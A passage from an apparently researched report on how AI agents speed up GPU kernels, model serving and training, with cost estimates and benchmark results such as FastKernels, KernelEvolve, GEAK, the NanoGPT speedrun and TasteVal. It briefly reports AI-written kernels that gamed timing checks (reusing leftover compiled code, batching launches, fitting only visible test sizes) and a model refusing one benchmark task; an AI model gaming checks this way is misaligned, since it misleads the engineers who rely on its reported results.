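The savings so far are calculated from kernels that researchers timed separately. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) put AI-written kernels into complete models and measured the result. Five agents rewrote the kernels, including those for multiplication and attention, of 11 models on B200 GPUs. The baseline was the code that production systems use, such as the serving software vLLM.

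In separate tests, kernels from four of the agents achieved average speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times, depending on the agent and the size of the component. But when the researchers put each agent's winning kernels into a model unchanged, the model ran correctly in only 22 of 110 attempts. Most of the kernels they had to remove either conflicted with PyTorch's compiler or crashed on input shapes that the separate tests had not included. Some sets of kernels passed every separate test and still ruined the model's output.

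Kernels also interfered with each other. Of the faster versions of whole layers that the agents wrote, 37% stopped giving correct results when the smaller kernels inside them were also replaced with AI-written ones. Letting an agent build on its own finished kernels helped it avoid this.

After the researchers removed the faulty kernels, the highest average speedup any agent achieved for whole models was 1.25 times, but that agent's kernels worked in only 9 of the 11 models. Another agent, KDA, averaged 1.13 times, and its kernels worked in all 11. Claude Code had matched or beaten KDA in the separate tests, but its kernels worked in only 6 models. KDA uses the same Claude model with added steps for planning and review, which seem to have mattered more than raw kernel speed.

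The gains were largest in models that spend much of their time in the rewritten kernels, as Amdahl's law predicts. The image model YOLOv10 ran up to 2.2 times as fast, and the protein model OpenFold3 up to 1.7 times. The serving speed of mainstream language models stayed within 6% of the production speed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best sets of kernels raised throughput by 2%, and the worst lowered it by 4%.

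The 2% is close to what Agarwal and colleagues projected, although these agents could also rewrite the kernels that the projection treated as optimal. It is also less than vLLM gained from its own updates between March and July 2026, which raised the median model's throughput by 7% on the B200 and by 3% on the older H200.

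## AI-written code in commercial serving and on newer chips

On Nvidia's chips, AI-written kernels raised the throughput of a mainstream language model by 2% at best. Companies report much larger gains for unusual models or chips with less mature software: over 60% for one of Meta's advertising models, and 25% to 108% for language models on AMD's GPUs. These figures come from the companies that built the systems, and some of the figures have no named baseline.

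The companies mostly report throughput, the amount of work a chip does per second. If throughput rises by a fraction *g*, the chip time needed for the same work falls by *g*/(1 + *g*). So 60% more throughput cuts chip time by 37.5%.

### Meta's KernelEvolve

Meta runs its advertising models on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, ordinary processors, and MTIA, a chip it designed itself. Each type needs its own kernels. *KernelEvolve* (2025), Meta's paper on its system of the same name, estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write a kernel for one platform. At that rate, 100 kernels would take one expert 4 to 15 years. Meta has more than 1,500 ad-ranking models and over 200 operations just for preparing their data, and new chips arrive every 12 to 18 months.

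KernelEvolve searches for kernels much as AlphaEvolve does. An engineer specifies the operation, the chip and the target speed. A language model, such as Claude 4.5, GPT-5 or one of Meta's own, then writes candidate kernels, usually in Triton. Each correct candidate is scored by its speedup over compiled PyTorch, and incorrect ones score zero. The candidates form a tree, with each kernel branching from the one it modifies. The system sometimes develops the fastest branch and sometimes a less explored one. Profiling tools show whether memory access or arithmetic is limiting a kernel's speed, and the system adds this information to the next prompt.

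Public language models were not trained on code for MTIA, so Meta keeps a library of chip manuals and lessons from earlier searches, and adds the relevant pages to the prompt. If a kernel is limited by memory bandwidth, for example, the model gets the documentation on MTIA's memory. To support a new chip, engineers can then assemble the documents instead of writing thousands of kernels.

Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a later engineering post, reports over 60% more inference throughput for the Andromeda advertising model on Nvidia GPUs. The baseline was strong because it already used PyTorch's compiler and the vendors' libraries. The post also reports over 25% more training throughput for another advertising model on Meta's MTIA chips, which cuts chip time by about 20%, but it doesn't specify the baseline for that result.

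The Andromeda saving is more than four times the 8.6% that Agarwal and colleagues projected for serving a recommender, but it is still plausible. By Amdahl's law, the replaced kernels must have taken at least 37.5% of the running time, and the addressable share of running time in that recommender was 58.2%. If Andromeda's share was the same, its kernels would have had to become 2.8 times as fast on average. The paper's speedups for single kernels range from 1.25 to 17 times, but they are measured against PyTorch baselines that may be weaker than Andromeda's. Meta has not said how much of its total computing goes to Andromeda.

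Sometimes a kernel helps simply by letting an operation run on the AI chip. Without one, Meta may have to run the operation on separate servers with ordinary processors and send the results over the network. In one MTIA service with this arrangement, 99% of requests finished within 97 milliseconds, compared with 61 when the program sending the request prepared the data itself. The network added 10 to 20 milliseconds, a large part of a time limit of under 100. A single missing kernel can therefore keep a model off a new chip, even if the operation involves little arithmetic.

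Meta reports that the work now takes hours instead of weeks, but it doesn't say how much engineering time this has saved in total or how much the searches cost.

### Databricks' specialised kernels

Software for Nvidia's chips can also be immature when an operation is new. *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, by Li, Khudia and Jin, describes Proteus, a system at the data company Databricks that writes separate kernels for the input sizes a service actually receives. Individual kernels it wrote for Qwen 3.5 122B, an open language model, ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast on Nvidia's B200 as the best ones available in vLLM. These kernels are for the model's Gated DeltaNet layers, the substitute for attention on which Nvidia's AVO agent also had its widest lead over expert code.

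The one kernel the post covers in detail had a smaller speedup, running at 1.6 times the baseline's speed for its best input size. That version is safe only for that size, so the service needs other kernels for other sizes. Databricks doesn't report the saving for the whole service. If such kernels took 10% of serving time, speedups of 1.8 to 5.2 times would cut total serving time by between 4% and 8%.

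Proteus times only candidates whose output matches a controlled reference. It also uses hidden tests, re-timing and a physical speed limit, similar to those described for KernelBench. Several early results were unfair comparisons. One kernel reused compiled code left over from an earlier attempt. Another sent the GPU a whole batch of operations at once, while the baseline launched them one by one. A third was fast only on the sizes in the visible tests. Databricks now also clears leftover code, times the kernel and the baseline the same way, and cross-checks with other timers where needed. These checks have to run repeatedly on real GPUs with nothing else running, so checking kernels, rather than writing them, determines how fast the search runs.

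### Why the gains are larger on AMD's chips

Agarwal and colleagues treated matrix multiplication and attention as already optimal. This is roughly true on Nvidia's chips but often untrue on AMD's, so much more of the running time on AMD's chips is open to improvement.

AMD's *GEAK v4* (2026) describes an agent system, run with Claude Opus 4.8, that tunes a whole serving system. It measures where a live server spends its time and ranks the kernels by their share of that time multiplied by the speedup it thinks achievable. It keeps a change only if the server as a whole gets faster and its output still matches. The baseline in each case is the same server before tuning:

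| Model | AMD chip | Main change | Gain in throughput | Cut in chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | MI300X | Matrix multiplication moved from Triton to FlyDSL | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | MI300X | Matrix multiplication moved from Triton to CK | 60% | 38% |
| MiniMax M3 | MI355X | Sparse attention rewritten in Triton | 42% | 30% |
| Kimi K2.6 | MI300 | Mixture-of-experts kernel rewritten in Triton | 25% | 20% |
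| DeepSeek V4 Pro | MI355X | Attention rewritten in TileLang, or moved to Triton | 47% or 108% | 32% or 52% |

If the new kernel was the only change to Qwen3-14B, matrix multiplication must have taken at least 49% of the time, and the old kernel must have been poor. Not all of these gains need new code. GEAK first tries different settings and existing alternatives because they take less work to test. CK is AMD's own set of kernel-building tools.

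The MiniMax kernel shows that portable code can be poorly suited to a particular chip. It processed text in blocks of 128 tokens, which worked on AMD's chips but didn't fit their matrix units and fast memory well. GEAK split each block into smaller pieces. It also found a step that used the matrix units to multiply by a single column, and replaced it with ordinary multiplication and addition. Output rose from 1,184 to 1,683 tokens a second, and the model's score on a maths test barely changed.

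Together AI, which serves open models, reports a bigger gain from agents that rewrite kernels and other serving code. Its *Together Compiler* (November 2026) advertises up to 3.7 times the throughput in under 24 hours. Cross (2026), in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*, reports that this figure is for tokens per GPU on AMD's MI355X and comes from the company's own benchmarks. Engineers must approve every change before it reaches customers. A 3.7-fold gain would cut chip time by 73%, but neither Together's summary nor Cross's article gives the baseline.

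The baseline matters a great deal on AMD's chips, because new models often run very slowly on them at first. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* (2026) records a 110-fold increase in 26 days, from 20 to 2,256 tokens a second per GPU, though the first version barely worked. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that MiniMax M3 became 3.14 times as fast on the MI355X as on launch day, with 32 requests running at once. It is unclear how much of this code AI wrote. But if ordinary development soon brings gains this large, an agent that finds them overnight mainly avoids weeks of slow serving.

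Nvidia's advantage comes largely from years of tuning by many more users. In *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)*, jianyuh (2026) judges that AMD's hardware is competitive and its software is the weak point. Individual optimisations work well on AMD's chips, but several of the most important ones perform badly when combined.

One would expect the same of in-house chips, which have fewer programmers and no public code for language models to learn from, but the evidence is thinner. Meta's gain on MTIA was smaller than on Nvidia's GPUs, although the two workloads differ too much for a fair comparison. On the non-Nvidia chip in Alibaba's data centres, none of the six models tested beat the company's own kernels without further help. A company with one chip and a few important operations may already have tuned them well.

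How much engineers have already optimised a setup therefore seems to matter more than who made the chip. VibeServe, from a University of Washington team, uses AI agents to write an entire serving system for one model, chip and workload. According to SyFI (2026), the team's own account, it only matched vLLM and its rival SGLang on a heavily optimised mainstream setup, but was 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast in other cases.

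### Cheaper porting and competition between chip makers

Developers have written most AI software with Nvidia's chips in mind, so a buyer who switches has to pay engineers to adapt it. Agents reduce that cost. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), Meta describes training recommendation models on AMD's MI350X, partly to save money and avoid dependence on one supplier. Training ran up to 1.5 times as fast as when Meta moved the models over directly. Agents helped port and tune kernels, but the speedup also reflects Meta's redesign of the models to use the AMD chip's larger memory and a tool it built to predict which kernel will be fastest.

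Porting affects the price of chip time in the cost identity. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* reports that the MI355X peaks at 2,687 tokens a second, 67% of the 4,021 on Nvidia's B200. At those speeds, the AMD chip produces cheaper tokens if it costs less than 67% as much per hour, and SemiAnalysis finds that its tokens are cheaper at some operating points. Software had made the AMD chip 7.7 times as fast in 25 days. If that factor applies to the peak, the chip had earlier reached about 9% of the B200's speed, and hardly any discount could have made up for that. More recently, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* found that the MI355X beat even Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, on performance per dollar when responses took between 40 and 60 seconds.

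Better kernels can't remove every disadvantage. On Kimi K2.5, AMD's MI355X was still about five times slower per GPU than Nvidia's GB200 rack. Most of the AMD systems linked only four or eight GPUs and did not split the work in the ways a whole rack allows.

If more buyers can switch away from Nvidia, it may have to lower its prices, which would benefit even customers who never port their code. Nobody seems to have measured this effect yet. GPU rents rose during 2026, so strong demand may be hiding it, and agents also improve the code for Nvidia's own chips. A price cut that comes out of Nvidia's profits would lower developers' bills but not the number of chips they need.

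### Language models as compilers

Cheaper porting also depends on the compiler, which translates programs in several stages. In Triton, a programmer describes operations on blocks of numbers. The compiler turns this description into an internal form that is the same for all chips, then a form for one kind of chip, and finally instructions. Along the way, it rewrites the program to run faster, for example by changing how threads share the data. Only the later stages differ between chips, so Meta can compile one Triton program for Nvidia, AMD and MTIA. Similarly, vLLM relies on PyTorch's compiler so that its developers don't have to tune every model by hand for every platform.

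Building those later stages for each new chip is expensive. Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a Compiler*, replaced them with a language-model agent that translated Triton kernels directly into PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language. They tested it on 12 common kernels across three generations of Nvidia GPUs and on 10 kernels from recent papers. The resulting code ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of the same kernels compiled by Triton with autotuning.

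The biggest gains came from changes that Triton's compiler doesn't make. BitDelta, the kernel with the 3.34-fold speedup, works with parameters stored as single bits, and the agent's version unpacked them directly into the tensor cores' inputs. For FlashAttention, the agent gave each thread a complete row of the softmax, which made the kernel 1.37 times as fast. But that speedup is over a Triton kernel, which is easier to beat than FlashAttention-4. Some translations were slower than Triton's, so a developer would want to keep the ordinary compiler as a fallback.

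A compiler follows fixed rules that engineers have tested on many programs, but a language model can make a new mistake each time it writes code. Costa and colleagues therefore had to extend an existing program that verifies PTX code.

This need for checking is central to the case for keeping compilers. The developers of TVM, an open-source compiler for AI models, made that case in November 2026, and Barber (2026) quotes it at length in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*. They argue that agents shouldn't have to reinvent the same tools in every search. A shared internal representation of programs lets everyone use the same checks for memory and timing errors, and the TVM developers have defined theirs in the proof checker Lean. They think future compilers may not compile anything but will still be needed to analyse and verify programs.

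Together's engineers are more sceptical about compilers' internal forms. They report, in passages Barber quotes, that agents with full access to the source code spent about 20% of their time reading it but could reach higher speeds than the compiler's internal form allowed, because that form could not express some optimisations. The two views are compatible if agents write in whatever language is fastest and use the shared form only for checking.

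Meta relies on a library of knowledge, but Together also found that giving its own agents one reduced their speedups by 25% to 31% for the same search time. Perhaps the agents' training had already covered most of what was in the library, which could not be true of a library for a proprietary chip like Meta's MTIA.

### When a search pays for itself

A search costs money for model tokens, for GPUs to test the candidates, and for engineers to review the result. Let *B* be the chip bill over the period in which the new code stays in use, and *f* the fraction of it that the code saves. Then

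$$\text{net saving} = fB - (\text{tokens} + \text{test GPUs} + \text{review})$$

and the search breaks even when *B* equals its total cost divided by *f*.

Suppose a company uses a billion tokens, which would cost about $1,400 at the price given earlier for Claude Opus 4.8. It tests kernels on eight H100s for a week, which costs $3,700 at $2.74 an hour. That leaves time for nearly 100 of GEAK's longer kernel searches, which took 104 minutes on average. An engineer then reviews the code for 40 hours at an assumed $150 an hour, or $6,000. The total is $11,100. Assume also that the code saves 5% and stays in use for six months, until a new model or chip replaces it. The larger company in this example spends ten times as much on every item:

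| | 8 GPUs | 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Serving bill for six months | $96,000 | $120 million |
| Saving at 5% | $4,800 | $6 million |
| Tokens | $1,400 | $14,000 |
| Test GPUs | $3,700 | $37,000 |
| Review | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Net result | $6,300 loss | $5.9 million gain |

A company that runs the $11,100 search breaks even at about 19 GPUs. It needs about 46 if the code saves only 2%, but only three or four if the code saves 30%, as GEAK's did on MiniMax M3. A small company using a poorly supported chip can therefore profit from a search that would lose money on a well-tuned chip.

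The small company also has trouble benefiting from its saving. Five per cent of eight GPUs is less than half a GPU, which helps only if the company rents by the hour or has more users waiting. It would usually do better to let someone else pay for the search. Databricks and Together can spread the cost over many customers, and if AMD or another company contributes its kernels to vLLM, all vLLM users get them free.

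Serving is generally a better target than training because the code can stay in use as long as the model does. ezyang (2024) makes this point about autotuning, where a training job leaves limited time to recover the cost. But a large enough training run can still be worth optimizing. Even a 1% gain on the hypothetical training run saves $114,000, about ten times the cost of the smaller search.

For a large service, the search is so cheap that the main financial risk is a faulty kernel. A kernel that took all 10,000 GPUs offline for a day would cost about $660,000 in lost chip time alone, or 11% of the six-month saving. Review by engineers is cheap by comparison, even at ten times the price assumed here.

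## Agents that improve training runs and choose experiments

AI agents can also make training cheaper by changing the training method so that a model reaches the same quality with less computation. They have set records at this on small models. In a test published in October 2026, the best AI model needed less than half the experimental chip time of the best human expert. But nearly all this evidence comes from small training runs and tasks with a score that agents can check quickly, and agents do much worse without such a score.

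### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, in the shortest time. Everyone uses eight H100s and trains on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The clock stops when the model's validation loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not trained on, falls to 3.28. For *N* tokens, the loss is

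$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3.8%.

Contestants can change the model's design, the training method or the kernels, so a record time reflects both algorithmic efficiency and systems engineering. They set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and published the code for each.

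A separate track isolates the training method. Contestants can change only the optimizer, the schedules, the parameters' starting values and a few settings, and whoever reaches the target loss in the fewest training steps wins. Because the model stays the same, 10% fewer steps means roughly 10% fewer operations in the cost identity, as long as the new optimizer adds little arithmetic.

### From copying records to setting them

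In 2025, agents struggled to reproduce speedups that people had already found. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each, an agent received the code for one record and tried to match the speed of the next, sometimes with hints about what the human contestant had changed. The models tested, which included o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often failed to reproduce the improvement even with detailed hints.

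By April 2026, the main leaderboard credited four recent records to AI agents. The following month, the AI company Prime Intellect described a larger attempt in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). It had let two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, work on the optimizer track for two weeks. The best public result at the start was 3,225 steps, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. Claude Code got down to 2,930 and Codex to 2,950, both below the human record of 2,990.

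The agents made about 10,000 training runs, which took about 14,000 hours on Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. Even at the H100 price given earlier, that chip time would cost $38,000, and it produced a 2% lead over the best human result. If the full 2% carried over to the hypothetical $11.4 million training run, it would save about $230,000, six times the cost of the chip time.

People soon retook the lead. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later comparison of 153 runs by 18 models, the human record stands at 2,600 steps, 21% below the baseline of 3,290. The table shows some of the best runs:

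| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

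Fable 5's lead comes partly from having more time. After a day, Opus 5 was only 35 steps behind. Fable 5 made half of its improvement in the first day and took more than a week to make the rest. GPT-5.5 had done far better in May, when it had two weeks and thousands of experiments, so results seem to depend heavily on the size of the search as well as the model.

The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage in one respect, because each worked alone for days while the human record built on ideas published by many contributors. But a company choosing a training method can use those ideas too, so an agent adds something for it only by going beyond the public record, as the two agents did in May.

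### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who also wrote NanoGPT, released a simple version of this kind of search in March 2026. The program, autoresearch, has an agent improve the training code of nanochat, Karpathy's small open-source language model. *AI Agents Auto-Optimize Nanochat LLM Training on One GPU* describes the loop:

1. The agent edits the file that contains the model, the optimizer and the training procedure.
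2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes, not counting start-up.
3. It measures how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. Fewer is better, and the measure stays comparable if the agent changes how the model splits text into tokens.
4. If the result has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries another.

Each trial takes five minutes, so about 100 fit into a night. Karpathy let an agent work for about two days, and it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. He then applied all the helpful changes to a model with twice as many layers. The time needed to train it to GPT-2's level fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

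That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.12, or an average of 0.6% for each change kept. Many of the changes were better settings or corrections to oversights in Karpathy's code. A person could have found them, but few would run 700 trials to do it.

The second test, on the larger model, mattered because a loop that keeps every apparent improvement also keeps some that are due to chance. Two training runs with identical code can end with slightly different losses if they start from different random numbers. If one useless change in 50 looked helpful by chance, the loop would keep 14 useless changes over 700 trials. The combined gain carried over to the larger model, so most of it was probably real.

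### Whether small-model gains carry over

Nanochat is still tiny even when its depth is doubled. The hypothetical training run takes 4.2 million chip-hours, 50 million times as many as a five-minute trial on one H100. Developers can't test hundreds of changes at full size, so they test on small models and hope the results hold for larger ones.

Whether improvements found in short runs on small models carry over to larger runs depends partly on the kind of change. The best learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, depends on the size of the model and the length of the run, so a developer has to tune it again for a bigger model. Limiting each run to five minutes also favours changes that speed up the first minutes of training, and these may not help in a run that lasts several months.

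The optimizer Muon is the best example of a method from the speedrun carrying over to large models. The developers of the Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later used it. But people invented Muon, and no developer seems to have published a similar case for a training method that an agent found.

Direct evidence is scarce because larger tests are expensive. OpenRSI, a research group with partners at the University of Washington and the University of California, Berkeley, plans a test in which agents improve the training of models with 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Each attempt would take 18,432 H100-hours, or about $50,500 at the price used here, which is still less than half a percent of the cost of the hypothetical run.

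Some changes are also expensive to test. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the example of reducing synchronisation between chips. This speeds up the training run, but the model may learn slightly worse, and the only way to find out is to run an expensive experiment.

### Engineering benchmarks

Two older benchmarks tested agents on a wider range of machine-learning work. One of them, METR's RE-Bench from 2024, has seven open-ended research tasks that human experts also attempted. *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with a METR researcher, reports that in the first results, models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 placed between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the human experts over eight hours. The models did better when they made several independent attempts and submitted the best.

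OpenAI's MLE-bench, also from 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction model. The best agent in the original test, using o1-preview, did well enough for at least a bronze medal in about 17% of them.

Both results are for models that are now about two years old, and testers have since needed harder tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including research tasks, and still could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. By September it was also using the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the contest, according to its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Strong results on that task were a main reason METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on work that a program can check. However, METR thought it unlikely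 that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Anthropic reviewed the published summary and could suggest edits.

AI companies also run similar tests and report them in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* notes that Anthropic has its models speed up a training program on ordinary processors, while OpenAI uses the speedrun's main track with one H100 for less than a day. These tests are useful for comparing one model with the next but are a poor guide to savings on a real training run, because a program on ordinary processors has none of the network traffic and few of the memory problems that slow down thousands of GPUs.

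Most companies will have people and agents working together. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an already trained model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone in the pilot used an AI model, so it does not show how much either one helped compared with working alone.

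### TasteVal

RE-Bench and MLE-bench can't distinguish an agent that chooses good experiments from one that writes good code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two skills by splitting the work between two agents. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports the result. The tested model then chooses the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed.

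The eight tasks include selecting training data, training small language models from scratch and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that future models can't learn the answers in training. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. The experts had the same budgets and coding agent, but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

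The main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$M = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needed to reach score } s}{\text{GPU hours the model needed to reach score } s}$$

Here *s* is the final score of whichever run did worse. If an expert used all 40 hours to reach a score that the model passed after 20, the multiplier is 2.

Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results varied so much from task to task. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but using the same seven tasks for everyone hardly changes its multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the figure in two steps, comparing Opus 5.5 with Opus 5.0 and Opus 5.0 with the experts. A direct comparison with the experts would have given Opus 5.5 no credit for anything it achieved beyond their best score.

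The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But final scores have kept doubling only about every 15 months, so newer models have mostly improved by reaching a good result sooner.

Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no component missing from the existing literature. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing method and 8% modified one. Forty GPU hours may be too little for invention, or the tasks may not need it.

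The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment and seldom dropped an idea partway through, which can waste chip time.

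### What better-chosen experiments are worth

AI companies use many chips for experiments, so a researcher who learns the same amount from fewer experiments lowers the cost of research. At a multiplier of 2.3, an experimental programme that would take an expert 1,000 hours on a given set of chips would take 435 hours. This saving doesn't require faster kernels, and it doesn't change the cost of the final training run unless the experiments lead to a better method.

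The saving for an AI company could be smaller. Its researchers already use AI, while TasteVal's experts designed their experiments without it. The tasks also involved running one experiment at a time on one GPU, whereas companies run many at once. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that sequential and parallel experiments are not interchangeable, because a researcher who runs ten experiments in parallel can't use the first result to choose the second experiment.

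An average TasteVal run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including GPU time at $2.50 an hour. Forty hours of GPU time costs $100, so most of the money went on tokens. An expert's run cost $9,123, presumably mostly in salary. At this scale, replacing the expert saves far more than using the GPU efficiently.

Spending more on reasoning to save chip time makes more sense when experiments are larger. An experiment that takes 10,000 H100-hours costs $25,000 at the same rate, so avoiding one would pay for a lot of reasoning. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether reasoning can replace experiments by making Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran. It used GPU time about 1.38 times as efficiently, though the result is also consistent with no gain, and the total cost rose by 53%. The extra reasoning isn't worth the money when the chip time costs $100. If the same efficiency held for the 10,000-hour experiment,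 it would save about $6,900 of chip time, probably much more than the extra tokens would cost.

A model can also save computing time by predicting results, because nobody needs to run an experiment whose outcome is already clear. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of a crude guess, that the next score will equal the last one, and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

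### Work without a clear score

All of this depends on having a score. The speedrun uses a target loss, autoresearch uses bits per byte, and TasteVal uses a scoring program that usually takes less than 10 minutes to run. Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the score on four tasks. The models knew that a hidden test existed but had to work out how to measure progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the comparison favors the experts, who could see their scores. A drop is plausible, though, because Opus 4.5 often tested its ideas on part of its own training data, and those results predicted the hidden score poorly.

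Models also fell short when Epoch AI gave them tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

The contrast with TasteVal may be partly due to scoring. In TasteVal, a model that makes a bad first attempt gets a low score and tries again. In much of a research group's work, the model gets no sign that its first attempt was poor. Epoch's work also includes analysis and writing, so it is less directly relevant to training costs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), a separate test that Epoch published in October, gave an early answer of no.

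METR found a similar divide in its capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on tasks that a program can check, but models were weaker where the work needed judgment. In METR's earlier work, the length of task that the best models could complete, measured by how long the task takes people, had doubled every four months. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It also concludes that capabilities relevant to AI R&D have become harder to measure.

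In one of METR's open-ended tasks, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Mythos 5 had a related problem in June, when it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information on an open-ended research task.

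Models also seem weak at choosing which problem to work on, a skill that fixed tasks don't test. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose the better of two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with research published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions of that research but did much worse on specific approaches. This measure penalises good ideas that nobody published, so it may underrate the models somewhat.

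According to Redwood's essay, an agent with a cheap test can make many mistakes, notice them and keep going, so it needs persistence more than judgment. Karpathy's agent tests each idea in five minutes. If each test used $50,000 of chip time, an agent that kept 20 changes out of 700 would spend $35 million to find them. In the essay's own experiment, agents worked on an AI research task that people had already optimised well. They made as much progress as an expert would in a few days to just over a week, mostly through small adjustments, and wasted time waiting for runs to finish. The agents used models from early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

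OpenAI's figures suggest that it still makes sense for people to choose the problems and measures while agents run the trials. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on its inference software. Agents are also becoming a large expense. Some OpenAI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, enough to rent about 350 H100s for 24 hours.

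## What human engineers have gained on fixed hardware

Before coding agents were in wide use, engineers typically made training on a new Nvidia chip 25% to 45% faster in its first year by changing only the software. Later gains were smaller. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time looks modest by comparison. Serving software has followed the same pattern, with larger early gains. Even so, utilisation in large training runs has not risen steadily, because engineers must redo much of the work for each new chip and number format.

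### Training on the same chip

The longest public record of such gains comes from MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies report how long their systems take to train standard models to a target accuracy. In the Closed division, they must all use the same model and optimizer (AIwire, 2020). If the chip also stays the same, almost any gain between rounds comes from systems engineering.

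Nvidia first submitted results for the A100 in July 2020. According to Nvidia's comparison, by June 2022 the same chip trained BERT, an early language model, 2.69 times as fast, a recommender 2.08 times as fast and the image classifier ResNet-50 1.46 times as fast. The average speedup (geometric mean) across the five models tested both times was 1.8 times. Most of that gain came by December 2021, when the average speedup had reached about 1.63 times. The next seven months added only 11%. Dell Technologies measured smaller gains over those seven months, 3.6% to 9.3%, on its own unchanged A100 servers.

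Nvidia also advertised a sixfold gain over the two years, but that figure seems to describe its largest clusters. Spreading a run over more chips shortens it but doesn't lower its cost.

For one of the BERT improvements, Nvidia's engineers began packing up to three texts into each training sample, because a sample has room for 512 tokens and many texts are shorter. This sped up training by 33% on 1,024 GPUs and 10% on 4,096. Their method was much like one from another company's earlier submission.

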